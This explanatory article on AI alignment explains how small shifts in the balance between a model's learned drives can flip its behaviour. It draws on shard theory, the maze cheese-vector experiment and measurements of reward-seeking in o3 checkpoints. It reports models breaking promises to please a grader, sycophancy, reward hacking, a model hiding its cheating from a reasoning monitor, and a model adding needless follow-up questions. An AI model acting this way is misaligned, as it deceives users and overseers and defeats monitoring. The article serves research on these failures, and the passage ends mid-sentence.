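# Discontinuous behavioral shifts from small changes in the relative strength of learned drives

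## What learned drives are and how their strength can be changed

A learned drive is an internal computation that a model acquires in training and that pushes its behaviour towards one kind of outcome, such as pleasing the user or avoiding harm. Large language models seem to have several such drives, which sometimes conflict. For example, when a user asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous, a drive to help favours a full answer, while a drive to avoid harm favours refusing. A drive's strength is how much it affects the model's behaviour when it conflicts with another drive.

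Developers often change the balance between a model's learned drives, usually by small amounts. If caution weakens slightly relative to the drive to help, the model might answer a few more borderline questions, or it might start answering a whole class of questions it used to refuse. Safety tests of last month's version are a good guide to this month's only if small adjustments have small effects. Researchers disagree about whether trained models contain separate drives at all. Shard theory, a hypothesis about how training builds values, holds that they do. The definitions below assume only that different pulls on behaviour exist and that their balance can shift.

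### Policies, values and the softmax

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that its total reward tends to rise. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected sum of rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86. The action value Q(s, a) is the discounted total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy.

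A policy need not always pick the action with the highest value. Many use the softmax, a function that turns a list of values into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ), where the sum runs over all available actions b.

In an example from *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the values 3.0, −1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of 0.932, 0.017 and 0.051 when the temperature τ is 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. As the temperature falls towards zero, the policy becomes greedy, always taking the highest-valued action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) relates this limit to standard models of consumer choice. Some papers use an inverse temperature β = 1/τ instead, as *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) does for human decisions. A β near zero then means nearly random behaviour.

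Language models use the same function. At each step the network computes a score for every possible next word or word fragment, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a chatbot, "value" is a simplified term for whatever inside the network favours one response over another, since the scores are not estimates of future reward.

Suppose a model can either answer a borderline request or refuse it, and let Δ be the value of answering minus the value of refusing. Under a softmax policy with temperature τ, the model answers with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/τ)). Suppose a slight weakening of caution moves Δ from −0.05 to +0.05. At a temperature of 1, the probability of an answer rises from 49% to 51%, and probably nobody notices. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from under 1% to over 99%. Under a greedy policy, it rises from 0 to 100%.

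The control parameter is the quantity that somebody changes slightly, here the relative strength of caution. The threshold is the value of the control parameter at which one behaviour gives way to another, here the point where Δ is zero. The cold softmax and the greedy policy have behaved similarly so far, but they differ when the change in Δ is smaller. If Δ moves only from −0.001 to +0.001, the softmax at a temperature of 0.01 goes from about 48% to 52%, while the greedy policy still goes from 0 to 100%. The greedy policy has a jump, which is a change in behaviour that does not shrink to zero as the change in the control parameter does. The softmax has a steep slope, which is a large but continuous change over a narrow range. A developer whose adjustments are coarser than that range will see the same thing in both cases.

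*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) gives about the simplest example of a jump. An agent on a grid receives the reward cx, where x is its horizontal position, so it should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. A small change in c reverses the best policy only if c crosses 0, where going left and going right tie in value. Jumps can also come from feedback, when a small change alters the number or stability of the states a system settles into (a bifurcation).

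### Reward weight and drive strength

Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining fits a neural network to a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often ideal responses for the model to imitate. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model writes responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score often combines several terms, such as correctness, safety and user approval, each with its own weight.

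In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It began rolling the update back three days after the rollout finished. The account shows that modest-looking changes had a large effect, but because it compares only the models before and after the update, it leaves open whether the behaviour changed abruptly or gradually.

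Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward in common policy-gradient methods strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. A reward weight is therefore not the strength of a drive, and a weight of 0.3 on user approval does not install a drive towards approval of strength 0.3. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens the robot's routines for recognising and fetching rubbish. It does not insert reward, or the trainer's intention, as a goal. Turner allows that a model which already acts on thoughts about reward may have those thoughts reinforced, so his claim is that the outcome depends on what was active in the network when the reward arrived.

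*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which trainers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead. The reward depended only on the coin, yet the agent ended up with a strong drive to run right and almost none to collect the coin.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, isolates the effect mathematically. Its simulated model has a mixture of three "cognitive patterns". One mostly fails the task. An aligned pattern and a misaligned pattern both complete it equally well in training, but the misaligned pattern behaves differently in new situations. Training changes the score θ of each pattern i at a rate

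dθᵢ/dt = πᵢ × (Rᵢ − R̄),

where πᵢ is the pattern's current share of the mixture, Rᵢ its expected reward and R̄ the average reward. The aligned and misaligned patterns have the same R, so only their starting shares separate them, and whichever starts ahead pulls further ahead. Runs from different starting mixtures look identical throughout training and then diverge in new situations. The reward function is the same in every run. This is a three-option model with simple dynamics, and Geodesic is explicit that it does not prove that language models behave the same way.

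There is some evidence from a large model, though. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter language model and a formula for how a behaviour grows or shrinks during reinforcement learning:

dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π).

L is the log-odds of the behaviour, π is the share of responses that show it, g is its reward advantage over the alternatives in standard deviations, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. The reward enters through g and the model's history through π. For the same g, the log-odds of a behaviour present in half of responses move about 25 times as fast as those of a behaviour present in 1%. Reflection fitted the constant on one run. A companion equation for the reward then predicted how much each reward component would improve across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. A forecast based only on the best that the starting model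 could reach in repeated attempts had a correlation of 0.46. Early versions of Beam rarely declined to answer factual questions, so the team first fine-tuned the model on examples of abstaining, because reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a behaviour that never occurs.

The training prompt also affects what a model learns from reward. Reinforcing reward hacking, which means scoring well by cheating the grader, tends to make a model misbehave more widely. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced this effect in a small open-source training environment and reduced it with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents the cheat as permitted or requested. Training rewarded much the same behaviour with and without this prompt, but the wider tendencies it produced differed.

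Inferring a reward weight from a drive is no more reliable. Reflection trained Beam on tool-use tasks, some of which required it to ask a simulated user for missing details. The model then began to ask needless follow-up questions in other conversations. Someone who saw only those conversations might have wrongly guessed that the model was rewarded for asking questions in chat.

Drive strength therefore has to be measured separately, and Højmark and colleagues do this for reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes the grader favours. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, even dishonestly, and the other implied that it rewards honesty. Both copies then received a task they could finish only by breaking a promise. With an early checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of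 OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, the copies broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. With a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which is good evidence that reward-seeking had strengthened relative to competing considerations. The gap is more informative than any single rate because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest than it had been before fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues also treat the result as specific to the kind of task, since a model may follow the grader in agentic coding but not in ordinary chat.

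### Changing the balance

Developers and researchers can change the strength of a learned drive by changing the reward, training the model further, or adding a vector to its activations while it runs.

In Beam's training on factual questions, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeded 50%. If Reflection had raised the abstention reward to 0.55, the threshold would have moved to 55%. The best action would have reversed only for questions on which the model's chance of being right was between 50% and 55%. A small change in reward can therefore reverse the best action on a single question while only slightly changing the overall rate of abstention across many questions of varied difficulty. These calculations describe the best policy, which a given training run may not reach.

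Further training, such as fine-tuning on new examples, can shift the balance between learned drives without any redesign of the original reward. When Højmark and colleagues compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to reward-hack, the average shift in behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the retrained version. The data used before reinforcement learning also matters. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) varied how often the pretraining data showed a useful switch from one choice to another, then ran the same reinforcement learning on each model. When 1 in 23 decisions in the data showed the switch, the model learned to make it in 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts. When the switch was rare, reinforcement learning tended to strengthen the model's existing habit instead.

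Steering changes a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes on, without changing its weights. Researchers can look for a direction in these activations that corresponds to a behaviour, for example by averaging the activations on prompts that the model refuses and subtracting the average on prompts that it answers. The result is a steering vector v. Adding it changes an activation h into h + αv, where α is the steering strength. A positive α should make refusal more likely and a negative α less likely, and setting α to zero restores the original model. However, α is not a measure of drive strength, because the vector may affect several drives at once and later layers transform the change in ways that need not be proportional to α.

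### What "abrupt" refers to

A report of an abrupt change in behaviour is hard to interpret unless we know which variable changed gradually. At least five such variables, called control parameters, appear in the literature.

| Control parameter | What varies | What each point on the curve is |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weight | How much one term counts in the training reward | A separately trained model |
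| Data share | The fraction of training examples that show a behaviour | A separately trained model |
| Steering strength | The multiple of a vector added to the activations | The same model, run differently |
| Model capability | How well the model can carry out each option | A different model, often a larger one |
| Training time | The number of training steps so far | A checkpoint from one run |

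Other quantities can play the same role, such as the diversity of the training tasks in the mathematical model of *Physics of RL*. In that model, the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse the tasks must be before it dominates.

Evidence about one of these parameters is not evidence about another, as the second simulation in Geodesic's post shows. In it, a model can attempt tasks faithfully, which succeeds 80% of the time, or use a hack that always works. From a favourable start, the model first learns the faithful approach, then turns sharply to the hack after enough further training. Lowering the hack's reward from 1 to 0.95 would not change where the model ends up, because prolonged training in this simulation always reaches the option with the highest reward. The sudden change over training time therefore doesn't show that the final behaviour is sensitive to small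 changes in the reward.

A change in capability can produce a threshold even when rewards stay the same. Ingebrand and colleagues describe an agent separated from a large reward by a treadmill that runs against it. An agent faster than the treadmill should cross and collect 10, and a slower one should take a reward of 1 elsewhere, so a slight gain in speed can reverse the best policy. Machine learning papers often call all these kinds of abrupt change "phase transitions", a term from physics. In physics the control parameter is usually something definite, such as temperature or pressure, but in machine learning writers have to specify it each time.

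## Whether trained models have separate drives

A developer can shift the balance between two drives only if the model has two drives to balance. In the simplest picture, each drive i gives every available action a score bᵢ(a), and the model acts on the weighted sum

S(a) = w₁b₁(a) + w₂b₂(a) + …,

where wᵢ is the strength of drive i in the situation at hand. The drives are separable if some change inside the network alters one weight and leaves the rest of the sum alone. Conflicts in behaviour don't prove that a network works this way. A chess program with a single evaluation function may rate an attacking move and a defensive move almost equally, yet it contains no drive to attack and no drive to defend.

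### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 as an account of human values. They define a value as an influence on decisions that past rewards have formed and that certain contexts activate, and they call such an influence a shard. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of a friend's smile, which triggers a person's reward circuitry. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke.

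Pope and Turner also trace how a shard might form in a baby who likes juice. She first learns a reflex, reaching for a juice pouch in plain view. Once she can keep track of things out of sight, reward also strengthens turning around to find a pouch behind her. Together these routines make up a juice shard. Other rewards build other shards, and the baby can't act on all of them at once. Pope and Turner describe this competition as bidding. An active juice shard makes the baby more likely to choose plans that should lead to juice, and perhaps less likely to choose other plans. They don't specify the mechanism that combines the bids, but the weighted sum above is one candidate.

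A shard should have the most influence in situations similar to those in which reward formed it, so the weights wᵢ vary with context. Pope and Turner use this to explain why most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, while few donate the price of the shoes to save a child far away. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the definition of a shard doesn't specify how similar past rewards must be to form a single one. The predictions for neural networks are somewhat more definite. Reinforcement learning should leave an agent with several goals, each active in some contexts, and researchers should be able to find and alter the parts of the network behind each goal.

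### The maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for such parts in a network of 3.5 million parameters. Turner supervised the project. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for moving a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner. This is an example of goal misgeneralization.

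Mini and colleagues collected about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner forked. The mouse reached the cheese in 71% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which seemed to affect the outcome even when the walking distance was the same. An agent that only sought to reach its reward quickly would respond only to walking distance. Visual closeness therefore appears to trigger cheese-seeking, as shard theory would predict. Describing the mouse as having two goals is still a simplification, since in some mazes it went to neither the cheese nor the corner.

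About halfway through, the network has 128 grids of activations, called channels, and eleven of them appeared to mark the location of the cheese. To check this, the team replaced the activations in these eleven channels with values from another maze. The swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations at this point in the network often drew the mouse to the corresponding spot. Small edits to all eleven channels worked slightly better than a large edit to one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, which suggests that the network has other cheese circuits that the team did not find.

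To reduce cheese-seeking, the team recorded the activations at the mouse's starting square with and without the cheese. The difference is a steering vector, which they called the cheese vector. Subtracting it throughout the maze made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent. The team also built a vector for the top-right corner, and adding it strengthened the corner's pull. In at least some mazes, applying both changes at once produced both effects, which is probably the study's best evidence that the two pulls are separable.

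It is unclear whether the effect of the cheese vector is graded or all-or-nothing. The team tried to optimise the steering strength but found that it made no appreciable difference, so their main results use strengths of +1 and −1. Any threshold would lie somewhere between 0 and −1. The effect was also one-sided. Adding the cheese vector did nothing, although a starting probability of 0.81 left some room for an increase, and subtracting the corner vector did not weaken the tendency to go to the corner. If the vectors simply raised or lowered the strength of a drive, behaviour would have changed in both directions.

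A likely explanation is that the cheese vector acts on what the network perceives. A vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of the same position, and subtracting it often has the same effect as removing the cheese. If the network already registers the cheese, strengthening that signal may change nothing. A reader commenting on the team's earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023), asked why one of the eleven channels should count as part of a motivation when it might simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. Another commenter replied that motivations must ultimately consist of such mechanical parts, and that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever circuitry attracts the mouse to a target that tracks the cheese.

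That seems fair as a point about definitions, but the difference matters for reweighting. Slightly weakening a mouse's cheese-seeking should not stop it from taking nearby cheese, but preventing it from seeing the cheese should. The experiment is closer to removing a drive's input than to slightly changing the drive's strength.

### Measuring relative strength from behaviour

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a short account of a study, describes how a late checkpoint of o3 was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. This case shows that a grader's reward criterion can override the request, but not how strongly such criteria influence the model in general. The full study measures that influence without looking inside the network.

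Besides testing honesty, Højmark and colleagues tested three choices of Python style that have no correct answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They set four parties against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. As in the honesty test, invented documents gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader wanted, and each copy believed that the other party wanted the reverse. Describing only one party's wishes had failed in trial runs. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

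The measure is a gap in log-odds:

gap = logit R(grader for, other party against) − logit R(grader against, other party for),

where R is how often the model uses a given style and logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). Suppose that each party's wish adds its weight to the score of the style it favours, and that the model chooses by softmax with temperature τ. The gap then equals 2(w_G − w_D)/τ, where w_G is the grader's weight and w_D the other party's. The model's own taste for the style cancels out, and a positive gap means that the grader counts for more. On this scale, the promise-breaking gap grew from about 0.75 at the early o3 checkpoint to about 4.2 at the late one.

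For the style choices, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each of four checkpoints from the o3 run and tested them on 14 coding tasks. The average gap grew between the first and last checkpoints in all three pairings that included the grader, with a posterior probability that rounds to 1. The pairings without the grader changed much less. Training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, not to every party the documents described.

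The shift looks gradual across the four checkpoints. The average trended upward, and on two of the tasks the rise was pronounced and nearly steady. On some others it was weak or uncertain, and in a coding task built around an ethical dilemma the grader's advantage over users probably shrank. But a sharp change could have occurred between two neighbouring checkpoints. Averaging can also hide jumps, because 14 tasks that each switched abruptly at a different time would produce a gradually rising average. The honesty result compares only an early and a late checkpoint, so it can't show whether the change between them was gradual or abrupt.

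The gap could also have grown for reasons other than a stronger pull from the grader. One is a fall in τ, which would make the model more decisive about everything. This would enlarge gaps that were already positive and leave those near zero unchanged, which is roughly the observed pattern. But it should also have made the model's original style preferences much more extreme, and Højmark and colleagues found only modest and mixed changes in those on short Python tasks. Late checkpoints may also have recalled the invented documents more often. The growth persisted when the team kept only the responses whose reasoning recalled the documents correctly, although on ten of the tasks this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses.

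The team also tested the method on models with known loyalties. They trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing lean towards the grader. The copy did side with users more than the original had. The method therefore seems more reliable for detecting changes in the relative strength of drives than for identifying which party a model favours most.

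### The "one big circuit" objection

A network could grow more deferential to the grader without having a separate part that pursues the grader's approval. The whole network could be one tightly coupled circuit. Each reward in training would then slightly change the probability of every action by altering many parts of the network together, and nothing inside would correspond to a weight wᵢ. Image classifiers look somewhat like this. Detectors for curves feed detectors for fur, which feed detectors for dogs, and each later feature draws on many earlier ones. Researchers have isolated more self-contained circuits in language models, such as one that continues a repeated pattern in a text. But these circuits carry out narrow operations, and their existence doesn't show that caution or helpfulness has its own circuit.

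A network could also have separate parts that aren't drives. It might first classify its situation and then take the one action that suits that kind of situation. Possible classifications would then compete, but there would be no competing goals to reweight. The cheese vector fits this account at least as well as it fits shard theory.

The maze experiments are evidence against complete coupling. If every part of the network affected every choice equally, the team could hardly have suppressed cheese-seeking with one vector, strengthened the pull of the corner with another, and combined the two. The separation is incomplete, though. Averaged over all squares in 30 mazes, swapping activations recorded with the cheese somewhere else into the eleven cheese channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26%, compared with 0.88% for activations recorded with the cheese in the same place. Turner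 had expected a somewhat larger difference, according to the blog post. Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as redundant and distributed.

Højmark and colleagues cite a comparable experiment on a large language model, in which Anthropic steered Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of a grader. The steering changed the model's behaviour, mainly its habits of style and presentation, and lowered its reward in training. Anthropic did not find a matching feature with a second interpretability method. The experiment is some evidence that researchers can alter part of a model's responsiveness to graders, but it is far from showing that caution, honesty and helpfulness each have a separate weight.

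### Which arguments need separable drives

Much of the reasoning about abrupt changes works even if the objection is correct. Two actions can tie in value however those values are computed, including by the chess program's single evaluation function. Jumps from feedback don't depend on separate drives either; they require that a system's current behaviour affects how that behaviour changes next. To plot refusals against a share of the training data, or against steering strength in a dose-response curve, researchers only need to be able to count the refusals.

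Whether drives are separate matters when someone attributes a change in behavior to one of them. If a model starts to answer questions that it used to refuse, its caution may have weakened or its drive to help may have strengthened. We can't tell which from this conflict alone, because the model's choice depends only on the difference in strength between the two drives. The two changes could still affect its behavior differently elsewhere. For example, weaker caution might also make the model more likely to delete files without asking, even when no user is pressing it to.

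Predicting one conflict from others also requires the drives to have stable weights. If each party in the contrastive study had a single weight, the gaps between parties would add up. For example, a gap of 2 for the grader over users and a gap of 1 for users over the EU regulation would imply a gap of 3 for the grader over the regulation. The study's six pairings make it possible to check this. If the gaps did not add up, a developer would have to measure each conflict separately.

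## Why the best policy jumps at a tie

One borderline request is enough to show how a tie produces a jump. Suppose a model can comply with the request, refuse it or give partial help, and a grader scores each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for caution. Complying scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for caution, refusing scores 0.1 and 0.9, and partial help scores 0.5 on both. If the developer puts weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on caution, the totals are

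comply: 1.0w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.8w

refuse: 0.1w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.8w

partial help: 0.5w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5.

The best policy is to give the response with the highest total. At w = 0 that is refusing, which totals 0.9, while complying totals 0.2. As w rises, the total for refusing falls and the total for complying rises at the same rate, until both equal 0.55 at w = 0.4375. Above that, complying is best. Partial help stays at 0.5, so it is never the best response.

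When w moves from 0.437 to 0.438, the best response switches from refusing to complying, so the caution score drops from 0.9 to 0.2 and the helpfulness score rises from 0.1 to 1.0. A smaller step across the tie at 0.4375 has the same effect. The total reward hardly changes, because at the tie the gain in helpfulness (0.9 × 0.4375) exactly offsets the loss of caution (0.7 × 0.5625). It is 0.5504 at both values of w. A developer who watched only the total would miss the switch, which a separate plot of the caution score would show at once.

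The size of the jump depends on which other responses are available. If partial help scored 0.6 on both caution and helpfulness, it would be the best response for every w between 0.375 and 0.5. The caution score would then fall in two stages, from 0.9 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 0.2. More good compromises would break the fall into smaller steps. If the possible responses formed a smooth outward curve, such as a quarter circle on a graph of caution against helpfulness, the best response would move along it gradually as w changed. Language models can write a wide range of responses to most requests, so a jump from 0.9 to 0.2 requires the intermediate responses to score badly. That seems more likely for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to delete a file, than for questions of tone.

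The threshold also depends on the units of the scores. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) warn in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that a reward on a much larger scale can dominate the total even when its weight is small. If helpfulness scores ran from 0 to 10, so that complying scored 10 and refusing 1, the best policy would switch at a w of about 0.07.

The same arithmetic applies when w is the strength of a learned drive, if the model always takes the action with the largest weighted sum. The two thresholds may differ, because training does not copy reward weights into a model.

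### Many weights, few policies

Most tasks involve a series of decisions, and researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning study tasks where several rewards favour different choices. They usually combine the rewards in a weighted sum, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes as by far the most popular method. Any fixed policy has a certain expected helpfulness and a certain expected caution, so its weighted total plotted against w is a straight line, as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains. If we draw the line for every policy, the highest line at each w gives the best achievable total. These highest segments meet at corners, and the slope increases at each corner as w grows.

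The slope of each piece is its policy's helpfulness minus its caution, which is −0.8 for refusing and +0.8 for complying. The slope can only increase with w, so raising w, the weight on helpfulness, never makes the best policy less helpful, and the best policy never returns to an earlier balance of helpfulness and caution. Where behaviour jumps, the total has a corner: its slope changes suddenly, but the total itself stays continuous. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best total is continuous and piecewise linear for any number of rewards.

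The best policy is piecewise constant. A task with finitely many situations and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, and for any weighted sum, at least one of them is best. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) describes a finite set of policies that includes a best one for every weighting. Since w can take infinitely many values, one policy must stay best over a range of w, and another replaces it only at the border of that range.

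Ingebrand and colleagues, whose grid agent turns around when c crosses zero, suggest building this pattern into the network that estimates values. Their network has a separate output for each component of the reward, multiplies each output by that component's coefficient, and adds the results. The outputs also depend on the coefficients, so they can change abruptly where the best policy does, even though the best total cannot.

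At most borders the policy changes in only one situation. Li and colleagues prove this by plotting each policy's expected rewards as a point, with one axis per reward. If policies may randomise, the points fill a convex polytope, a flat-faced shape whose corners are deterministic policies. Two corners that share an edge almost always differ in their action in only one situation. The proof assumes that the agent discounts future rewards and might start in any situation. One changed action can still matter a lot, for instance if it determines whether an agent asks permission before a long series of steps.

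"Almost always" excludes coincidences, but developers can build them into a reward. If a grader gave the same three pairs of scores to the possible responses on 1,000 requests, the best policy would switch on all 1,000 at w = 0.4375. If the scores varied a little from request to request, the switches would be spread over a range of w, as they would for Beam's abstentions. Coarse grading makes a large overall jump more likely because it gives more requests the same scores.

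### Compromises that no weighting selects

In the original example, complying scores higher than partial help on helpfulness and refusing scores higher on caution, but neither scores higher on both. Partial help is therefore on the Pareto front, which *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines as the set of policies that no other policy equals or beats on every objective. But no value of w selects partial help, because it lies in a concave region of the front between refusing and complying, and a weighted sum finds only policies in convex regions, as *gTLO* (2022) explains.

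A model that randomly complied with four in every nine such requests and refused the rest would average 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.59 for caution, slightly better than partial help. But no weighting makes this mix the single best policy either. At w = 0.4375, every mix of complying and refusing has the same total, and at any other w, always complying or always refusing is better. A developer might also dislike the mix because two users with the same question could get opposite treatment, which the averages don't show.

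Other ways of combining the scores can select partial help. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) recommends Tchebycheff scalarization, partly because this method can reach the whole front. It multiplies a policy's shortfall from the best attainable score on each objective by that objective's weight, then selects the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The best attainable scores are 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.9 for caution. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.35 for complying, 0.45 for refusing and 0.25 for partial help, so the method selects partial help. Partial help remains the best of the three for any w between about 0.31 and 0.58.

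The best single response still jumps at both ends of that range. The jumps disappear if the policy may randomise and the method uses average scores. The best policy then complies with probability 0.9w/(0.7 + 0.2w), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and otherwise refuses. The jump in the original example therefore comes from maximising a weighted sum, not from conflicting objectives alone. With non-linear methods, however, totals no longer add up from one step to the next, which *gTLO* identifies as an obstacle for conventional reinforcement learning algorithms.

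### From a change in reward to a change in policy

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) extends the analysis to any small change in reward and applies it to language models. The situation s is the text so far, the action a is the next token (a word or word fragment), and each token earns a reward R(s, a). Xu traces how a change in reward affects the action values, then the set of best actions, and then the policy that chooses from that set.

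The action values change smoothly. Let δ be the largest amount by which the reward changes for any token in any situation, and let γ be the discount factor. The change can shift an action value by at most δ at the current step, γδ at the next, γ²δ at the one after, and so on. These terms sum to δ/(1 − γ), so no action value under the best policy moves by more than that. If γ is 0.99 and the reward changes by up to 0.001 per token, the values move by up to 0.1. If a grader scores only the finished response, the change counts once and the values move by at most δ.

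The set of best actions is less stable. A small enough change in reward cannot make a clearly worse action best, but it can remove one that was tied for best. In the example, complying and refusing are both best at w = 0.4375, and any increase in w makes complying the only best action. Partial help is worse by 0.05 there, so a tiny change cannot make it best. More generally, the best action stays best if its lead exceeds 2δ/(1 − γ).

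Whether the best policy jumps depends on whether actions tie for best. Xu proves that the policy changes continuously if every situation has a single best action and still has one after any sufficiently small change in reward. Xu takes this to mean that small adjustments to the reward lead to minor, predictable changes in the text. With a finite vocabulary, however, a small enough adjustment changes nothing, because the policy is continuous and one that always picks the best token cannot move partway from one token to another.

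At a tie the policy can jump. Suppose that actions a₁ and a₂ tie for best in some situation and that the policy takes a₁. Xu raises the value of a₂ by a small amount ε, leaves the values of the other tied actions alone, and works backwards to a reward that would produce the new values:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected highest Q in the next situation).

This reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, which is less than 2ε. However small ε is, a₂ is now the only best action, so the policy has to switch to it.

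A policy that chooses evenly among tied actions still jumps when one action becomes better than the rest. Xu measures the jump by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of actions. With m tied actions, the jump is (m − 1)/m, which is 0.5 for two actions and 0.9 for ten.

Developers can use the same effect on purpose. If a model earns full reward for a correct answer in any format, a small bonus for one format makes that format strictly best. Xu suggests that this is why a model's style sometimes changes abruptly.

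### How often ties matter

The theorems apply to exact ties. Xu often extends the conclusion to actions of nearly equal value, but if the values differ at all, a small enough change in reward doesn't alter the best policy. The practical danger is that a change the developer considers small may be larger than the gap between those values.

Xu argues that exact ties are common in language models because many rewards are coarse. For example, a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one gives the same score to every line of reasoning that reaches the right answer. This seems right, but most of those ties are probably harmless. If two phrasings of the same sentence tie, a change in reward may switch the best policy from one to the other without anyone noticing. A tie matters when the actions differ in a way that people care about but the reward doesn't measure. For instance,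 an honest derivation and a fabricated one can both end in the correct answer.

Whether a change in reward breaks a tie also depends on which actions it favours. Xu's proof uses a reward designed to favour one of the tied actions. A change that raised both actions' values equally would preserve the tie, and a developer who adjusts a reward for an unrelated reason may make a change close to that.

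Xu also proves a result about incomplete rewards that doesn't involve a jump. If the training reward leaves out something people want, such as following formatting instructions, the best policy under that reward can still be worse than another policy under the full reward. Several of the cases Xu reviews as evidence fit this result at least as well as they fit the theorems about ties. In one, researchers trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B to reason by rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of prompts on which it obeyed every constraint fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. That share could have fallen because training didn't reward obeying constraints, without any threshold being involved.

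In another case, the researchers gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracted 0.0003 for every token by which the reasoning was longer or shorter than a target stated in the prompt. A response that misses its target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, so the penalty is not especially small, although Xu interprets it as a tie-breaker. The trained model also adjusts its length to match different targets, which is useful control but not evidence of a jump.

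The case that looks most like a jump involves cheating on coding tasks. Researchers added a penalty that applied when a monitor detected signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning, and the model learned to cheat without showing those signs. Xu describes this as an abrupt shift from one strategy to another, but concedes that the size of the change in reward is unknown, so it may have been large.

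### How randomness smooths the jump

Policies that keep some randomness don't jump at ties. One way to ensure this is to add a bonus of α times the policy's entropy to the reward at each step. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. The best policy is then a softmax with temperature α. Xu proves that, in every situation,

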